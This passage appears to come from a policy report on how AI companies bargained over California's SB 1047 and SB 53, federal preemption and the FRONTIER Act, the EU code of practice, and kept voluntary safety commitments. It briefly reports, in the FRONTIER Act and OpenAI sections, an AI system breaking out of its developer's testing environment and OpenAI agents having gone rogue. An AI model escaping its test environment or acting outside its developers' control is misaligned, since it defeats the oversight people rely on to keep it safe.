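In July 2024 Anthropic told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support SB 1047 but would if the legislature made a list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. It mainly objected to letting state agencies decide what such a plan should contain. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch, and state officials with no experience building these models might do worse.

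Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a plan but be free to choose what went into it. The state would punish companies that had no plan or lied about following it. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic justified this by arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

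This table shows what became of its main requests.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent dangers | Partly | Largely |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency got some of its powers | No such division |
| Let courts consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes | No liability clause |
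| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | No | No such duty |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No | Yes |

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom. The amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic (2024) now believed that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to act against a company before any harm had occurred. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but the letter clearly moved Anthropic closer to supporting it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account.

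These two letters are the best evidence in the episode that changing a bill can change a company's position. They were sent only four weeks apart, so the danger, and Anthropic's view of it, had little time to change. The letters also show that a company's first list of demands can overstate what it needs. Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made every change it requested, but it softened its position after getting about half of them.

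Some amendments to SB 1047 eased its requirements for developers, but at least one added to them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding outside audits from 2028, according to its June 2024 analysis. The version that passed would have required them from 2026.

### What the other companies, investors and employees asked for

OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom about it. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction were a national security matter, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. It also argued that states would weaken those agencies by hiring from the same small pool of experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested that states could instead deal with matters such as deepfakes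 and bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to making the attorney general and a new state board responsible for safety plans. But he objected because they were state bodies, and he proposed no amendments. Wiener probably could not have rewritten the bill to satisfy OpenAI while keeping it a state law on catastrophic risk.

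Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic duties on companies that release open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Sherman also thought developers would become liable for events they could not prevent. Google also expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener, according to ThePrint.

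The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote lengthy letters to lawmakers about SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower protections. That may be partly why whistleblower protection survived in SB 53 while audits and the shutdown duty did not. SB 53 protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have, however. SB 1047 would also have let employees report any dangerous AI model, even if its developer had broken no law.

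Investors were the most hostile to the bill. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long letter that attacked almost every part of it, from its legal basis to its shutdown requirement. The firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies and wrote mostly about start-ups. It said that only large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle such rules. It also said that an executive could face criminal charges for misjudging a risk, because the draft required a safety certificate signed under penalty of perjury. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, later asked Newsom to veto the bill.

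Some of these complaints were sound, and the legislature acted on them. The final bill had no perjury clause, and it exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records requests. Andreessen Horowitz had feared that competitors would use such requests to obtain secrets. The firm's claim that the bill would cover ordinary start-ups was weaker. It wrote that their training costs routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold, but its evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million from investors. Start-ups spend that money on many things, while the threshold counted only the computing power for a single model. Under the final bill, a start-up that made small changes to another company's model did not count as a developer.

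Some employees disagreed with their employers. Staff at Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill, as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports. These statements show that people with inside knowledge were divided, but not how many staff were on each side.

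### Were the objections good ones?

**The rules were premature.** This objection had substance, because there was no agreed test for whether a model could cause a catastrophe. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had made SB 1047 clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design. The bill required "reasonable care", and a court could judge a developer's care partly by comparing its safety plan with those of similar developers, so the standard could have risen as the industry's practices improved. But a developer would not have known in advance whether its plan was good enough, and if every company had a weak plan, no company would have looked careless by comparison.

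Anthropic and Meta both believed the science was immature, but Meta opposed the bill while Anthropic tried to rewrite it. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies knew which practices worked best. An objection with a rough time limit is more useful to legislators than a bare "not yet", because they can return to the company when the time is up.

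**The bill would harm open models.** SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A company that keeps its weights secret can watch how customers use a model and cut them off, but a company that has published its weights cannot. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that many start-ups use open models because they cannot afford to train their own, so they would suffer if companies such as Meta stopped releasing open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all support open models, shared the bill's general goal but asked Wiener to change the bill for this reason.

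CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies exaggerated when they told the Assembly that developers would be liable for any potential harm from a model built on theirs. The final bill excluded harm that the original model had not materially contributed to, and harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Still, Meta would have carried a legal risk that a company that kept its weights secret could manage more easily. SB 53 neither forbids a release nor makes developers liable for modified copies, so it largely removes that risk, along with whatever protection the earlier bill's rules would have given.

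**Companies would leave California.** In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Andreessen Horowitz gave examples of companies, including Tesla and Apple, that had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, but those decisions had nothing to do with AI safety rules. Apple and Meta's announcements that they would withhold AI models from the European Union were more relevant. Withholding models was the more believable threat, because a company can withhold a product much more easily than it can move its engineers. SB 53 is a poor test of either prediction, because its duties are so light that few companies would leave California or withhold models there to avoid them.

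OpenAI argued that AI safety was a federal matter, and it had a reasonable point about expertise. Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled in Washington, but the two companies differed over whether Congress would act in time. Anthropic doubted it and has been right so far, since Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by late November 2026. A company that would accept only a federal law was in practice choosing to go more than two years without a binding law.

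SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about a patchwork of rules. It prevents California's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risks. It also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### The working group between the bills

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. He thought it would miss small models used in dangerous settings and burden large ones used in harmless settings. He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models the same month, according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

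The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited public comments, and issued the final version in June. It set out principles and the evidence for them, and left legislators to turn the principles into rules. It did not endorse any bill or negotiate with companies over the wording of a law.

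Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on the report. The version the Senate first passed, by 37 votes to 0, dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The legislature wrote into the law that the group had "recommended sound principles", and it listed transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as ways to apply such principles.

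The law did not adopt everything in the report, which also discussed the value of outside assessment. Earlier proposals in the same session would have required audits and a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law requires neither. In September, legislators also made developers' assessments of internally used models confidential and added the ban on local rules, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

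The final law also doesn't address the objection for which Newsom is said to have vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 still picks out models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of where people use them. Newsom may have minded the threshold less because it triggered only lighter duties. He praised SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

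### Why the second bill became law

SB 53 required much less of developers, which is the most likely reason it met less resistance. Wiener's office said the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law so that companies competed on equal terms. Anthropic supported the bill, as economic theory predicts for a company that already published a safety plan and so had little to lose.

But SB 53 is weaker than the bill Anthropic had offered to support in July 2024, which would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe. Legislators gave up more than they needed to for Anthropic's support, so they must have made at least some of the concessions to win over others, possibly including the governor.

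OpenAI fits this explanation less well. It too had published a safety plan, and SB 53 would have been a small burden. Yet *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in 2025 that AI developers should have to comply only with federal standards. Its stated objection was to state regulation itself, which lighter duties did not address. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. CCIA and two other business groups opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. The committee warned that some positions might be out of date.

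Better evidence probably helped to justify having a law, and it may have persuaded Newsom that California needed one. Wiener's office cited the working group's finding that developers' own reports showed worrying jumps in dangerous capabilities. But evidence of greater danger is, on its own, a reason for stricter rules, and SB 53 was less strict. The companies' objections may therefore have determined which law California got.

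The value of wider consultation is harder to judge, because Wiener had also consulted widely the first time. He said in 2024 that his team had held hundreds of conversations about SB 1047 with supporters and critics. In 2025, by contrast, the governor had chosen the experts. Rejecting a bill based on the report he had asked for would have been awkward for him, and a company that attacked the bill's principles would also have been attacking his advisers.

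A new administration in Washington was also much less interested in regulating AI. Companies faced the prospect of many different state laws while politicians argued over whether Congress should override them. Some companies might have preferred a mild California law that other states could copy over the risk of harsher laws elsewhere.

All four things changed between September 2024 and September 2025, so two bills are not enough to tell how much each change mattered. A better comparison would be a bill with strong duties and a respected expert group behind it, or a weak bill without one. Anthropic's letters suggest that a bill's content matters to some companies regardless of other circumstances, but content alone is not enough for others, as OpenAI's letters suggest.

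### Later bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, but New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than SB 53's. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

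New York is a second case in which a governor signed a frontier AI law after its duties became lighter, but it is not independent of the first, since New York was partly copying California. Investors remained hostile after the amendments, and their super PAC went on to spend millions against Alex Bores, the act's co-author.

When states returned to audits in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. This suggests that lighter duties are not the only thing that can win companies over. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 began as a plan to register AI auditors. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than these bills and, unlike SB 53, makes audits mandatory.

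OpenAI's support for the Californian bills is hard to reconcile with its earlier view that only the federal government should regulate frontier safety. It may have given up waiting for Congress, or decided that it would rather help write state laws than keep losing arguments about whether states should have them. Its support for a certification scheme is less surprising than support for strict liability would be, because passing an audit gives a developer something to show customers and courts, whereas accepting liability only exposes it to lawsuits.

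Anthropic has moved further than OpenAI on enforcement. In 2024 it called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach", but its October 2026 proposals to California would give the attorney general such a power. OpenAI's proposals that month included a shutdown duty much like the one in SB 1047, a bill it had opposed. Both companies also favoured reporting a wider range of incidents, closer to the definition in SB 1047 than to the one in SB 53.

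These changes came a little over two years after Anthropic wrote that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years. They are some evidence that Anthropic, at least, meant it when it called SB 1047 premature. They also count against the idea that companies will only accept weak rules. But a developer could still fight over the details once a legislator turned its suggestions into a bill.

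A state bill may fail even if an AI company supports it. Utah's HB 286 died in 2026 after the White House opposed it. Legislators in a Republican state had good reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president, regardless of what AI companies thought of the bill.

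## Bargaining over national and European rules

In March 2025 the White House was collecting proposals for its AI policy, and several companies asked it to seek a federal law overriding state AI laws. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" arrangement in which developers would tell the federal government what they knew about risks. In return, participating companies would be protected from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047.

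Lehane said that states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and argued that a patchwork of laws would slow American companies down. He also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than Chinese ones. This second argument is a weaker case for national rules, because a federal law would have much the same problem.

Opponents suspected that the companies wanted no binding rules at all. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), he saw little agreement in Congress on what federal AI rules should say, and no evidence that companies could not comply with existing laws. If Congress overrode the states and then failed to agree on a replacement, developers would have neither state nor federal rules to follow.

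A company that wanted strong rules could still prefer one set to fifty, so its request for preemption doesn't settle which side is right. We can learn more from the terms it would accept in exchange.

### What a patchwork costs

The best-known figure in this debate comes from CCIA, the technology trade association that opposed SB 1047. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

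Those assumptions determine almost the whole result. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in tax, so $561 billion of revenue implies more than $3 trillion of extra output. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as Wagener assumed, the saving would be closer to $320 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, the saving would be about $39 billion. The estimate covers only the federal budget and doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance or the harm that state laws might prevent.

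CCIA's figure is even less useful for judging rules on frontier developers. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, covering many uses of AI, and 131 of them became law. By mid-2026, only California, New York and Illinois had passed the kind of frontier safety law that Congress was considering replacing. Overriding those three laws, which bind a handful of companies, would save far less than overriding all state AI laws.

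A patchwork is also less of a burden when a company can satisfy every state at once. A developer that reported everything within New York's 72 hours would also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. It would still have to deal with different forms and definitions. But much of its objection would be that the strictest state had set the standard for the whole country, so it would be objecting to strictness as well as inconsistency.

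### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Congress has often replaced state rules with national ones, as it did for trucking in 1994, but it has hardly ever removed state rules without replacing them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium's sponsors could try to pass it without Democratic votes, and they offered safety advocates no concessions.

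They did offer the states money. States that refused the moratorium would lose access to $500 million in new broadband grants, and a state that took any of it risked its share of a $42.5 billion fund if it broke the terms. From the companies' point of view, this put the most pressure on the wrong states. New York was much more likely than Montana to regulate AI, but its share of the larger fund equalled 0.3% of its state budget, compared with 22% for Montana.

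Republican senator Marsha Blackburn objected, so the sponsors offered to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. But the exempted laws still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", which would have given companies grounds to challenge them in court. The compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

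On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money. He needed no votes for the order, so he did not have to give anything in return. But he could not override state laws by executive order. Even Lehane had acknowledged in his proposal that preemption would take an act of Congress.

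The administration could still put pressure on states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original act, so the state might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

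By then, Republicans in Washington were offering more in exchange for preemption. In March 2026 Blackburn proposed a bill that combined it with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes this as an attempt to overcome resistance that had come partly from Republicans.

### Audits in return for a freeze on state laws

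In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered safety advocates a more substantial trade in a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems. The audits and the limits on state regulation would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

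*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. Another, NetChoice, feared that the audits would expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

Many people who wanted audits were unwilling to accept preemption of state laws in return. Brendan Steinhauser, the safety campaigner, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. In a joint letter, 203 legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called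 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Accounts conflicted over which state laws would remain in force. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override California's safety disclosure law or Illinois' SB 315. But Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish federalizing from preemption. Her office's account is probably more reliable, since she helped write the draft.

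Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption to gain more support. On 23 July they introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws to developers.

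Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Trahan said in a statement republished by Capitol Releases that her office had worked with the group to address its concerns. This is one of the clearest cases of revisions to a bill winning support, though Trahan had an interest in presenting it that way.

The bill's sponsors agreed on its text though they had different reasons for backing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Republican Scott Franklin liked that it spared start-ups, while Democrat Scott Peters wanted to avoid fifty sets of rules. Republican Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

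### What the companies would accept

The table shows how five developers' positions on government rules changed. Google's and Meta's 2025 positions come from their submissions to the White House, as reported by Obsolete.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March: override state frontier rules and rely on a voluntary federal partnership | June: override them once a full federal framework exists. September: make federal rules mandatory |
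| Anthropic | March: no mention of preemption | June: keep state powers unless Congress passes a strong law. October: draft bill overriding some state rules |
| Google | March: override state laws and create a national framework focused on security | By July: independent testing and a US-led body |
| Meta | March: override state laws that conflict with the president's agenda | No government review before release |
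| xAI | July: sign only the safety chapter of the European code | By May: lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act |

A trade association's requests may differ from those of its members. In 2025 TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Its members included Anthropic, which had not asked for preemption in its own submission.

OpenAI's position changed a great deal. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) still wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier AI, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and encouraged states to keep legislating until it acted.

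Lehane also endorsed four California bills: SB 813 and AB 1405 on outside assessors and auditors, SB 1119 on chatbots for children, and AB 1864 on screening orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although in 2025 the company had told Newsom that developers should have to follow only federal standards.

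OpenAI gave up little by making these endorsements. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that SB 813 does not itself require any developer to hire an assessor. Lehane named no federal bill, though OpenAI was supporting the FRONTIER Act by late November.

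Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, argues that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers, so the company is unlikely to be trying to drive them out.

OpenAI says it reconsidered because AI capabilities had jumped. But it also had other reasons to look responsible, since some of its own AI agents had recently gone rogue and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The political climate may matter too. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (March 2025) observed that leading AI companies had stopped begging for regulation and started talking about beating China. OpenAI's position could change again if politics helped to change it the first two times.

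In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

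Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" in comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, he preferred the draft's rules on auditors' access to information but thought it much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on regulators' power to write detailed rules.

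Bullock also suggested that, profit aside, those weaknesses might exist because Anthropic does not trust the president's officials to use such powers fairly. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer could accept strict rules and still want a judge to decide when they apply.

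Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended preemption by arguing that some members of Congress would not vote for new federal rules without it. But he promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this inadequate. Still, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the planned revision only four days after the leak, so public criticism can evidently influence a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

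### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

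Trahan is in effect giving up some Republican and industry support to win over people who objected to limits on the states. Companies would gain a common minimum standard but not the single standard they had asked for. Courts might have to decide what "more protective" means. If a state required incident reports sooner than the federal law did, but for fewer kinds of incident, either side could claim its law was stricter.

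By 1 December Congress had passed none of these bills. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

The Democrats could then pass it in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trahan may therefore still have to give up part of the floor to win Republican votes.

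### The European code of practice

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before settling how developers of general-purpose models should comply with it. This left companies able to bargain over the details of a law they could no longer prevent. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

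The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three. OpenAI says it was the first American company to do so. Google signed despite warning that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about outside testing, since the act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but does not require outsiders to do it, while the code makes outside evaluation the normal practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach, so it was not objecting to safety rules as such.

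Signing the code gives a company a clearer way to show that it obeys the law. The Commission said signatories would face less paperwork, because regulators would mainly check whether they were following the code. Meta must instead explain its own methods and may get more requests for information. xAI must also explain its own methods for transparency and copyright. Regulators can also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine, which can reach 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

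The drafting process won signatures from OpenAI and Google, which had both opposed SB 1047, but the code became weaker in some ways during drafting. The third draft took large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess. The final version lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. We can't tell how much of this the companies caused, because governments and legal experts also wanted changes.

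Even so, the code requires more than California's SB 53, which only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The binding law behind the code probably helped, because it applied to companies whether or not they signed the code.

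## Whether companies keep promises, and who can check

A company that signs the European code makes a promise backed by binding law. Most of the other safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 had no such backing, so a company that broke one would normally pay no fine. Game theory suggests that such a promise can still hold if rivals or the public can see a breach and respond to it. It therefore matters how well companies have kept their promises and who can check.

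### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They said they would test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

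Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording, and answered them for all 16 companies. For the promise about risks to society, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, found by hand and with an AI search tool. A company got a point if this material was enough to show it had done what it promised.

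OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. This doesn't prove that membership makes companies keep promises, because all six signed in July 2023 and so had more time than nearly all the others to comply and to write about it. Two of the 30 questions are also about sharing information through a forum or similar body, so membership may have raised their scores directly.

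The scores could be too low, because only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything. A company might protect its weights well but not describe how, since a description could help thieves. Some promises also didn't suit some companies. Meta scored zero on protecting weights, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, and a few of the other signatories hardly developed models.

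The scores could also be too high. A company that describes its testing can earn the point even if the testing was perfunctory, and Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports that might have contradicted the description. The scores don't measure how much the promises achieved, either. OpenAI had already hired outsiders to look for dangers in GPT-4 before it made any promises to the White House, so it might have earned some of its points without them.

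The July 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could have released a weaker, untested model without breaking its promises. The White House also did not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and a public report from each company, perhaps six months later, on what it did to meet them.

Two other scorecards are broader and don't mainly measure whether companies keep promises, so a company could keep a modest promise perfectly and still score poorly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. The institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each.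 The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, scored companies out of 100 for what they disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety plans. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of these developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, judged the danger of their own models partly by comparing them with competitors' models. Under such a plan, a company might lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model with weaker ones.

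These clauses have changed over time. In 2023 Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then also lobby for regulation. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with more conditions. It would publicly acknowledge any reduction in its safeguards, remain more protective than the rival, and make the change only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

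Both companies argue that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, because if a would-be poisoner can already use an unprotected model, a second one may add little danger. The argument is much weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A rival's chatbot with 10 million users would harm 100 people. If a company with 50 million users then dropped its safeguards too, its chatbot would harm another 500.

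A company would also have to judge its rival correctly. Developers don't publish all their safeguards, and their announcements may exaggerate what their models can do. Even judging one's own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections although it hadn't determined whether the model definitely needed them. Williams and colleagues note that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards by arguing that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

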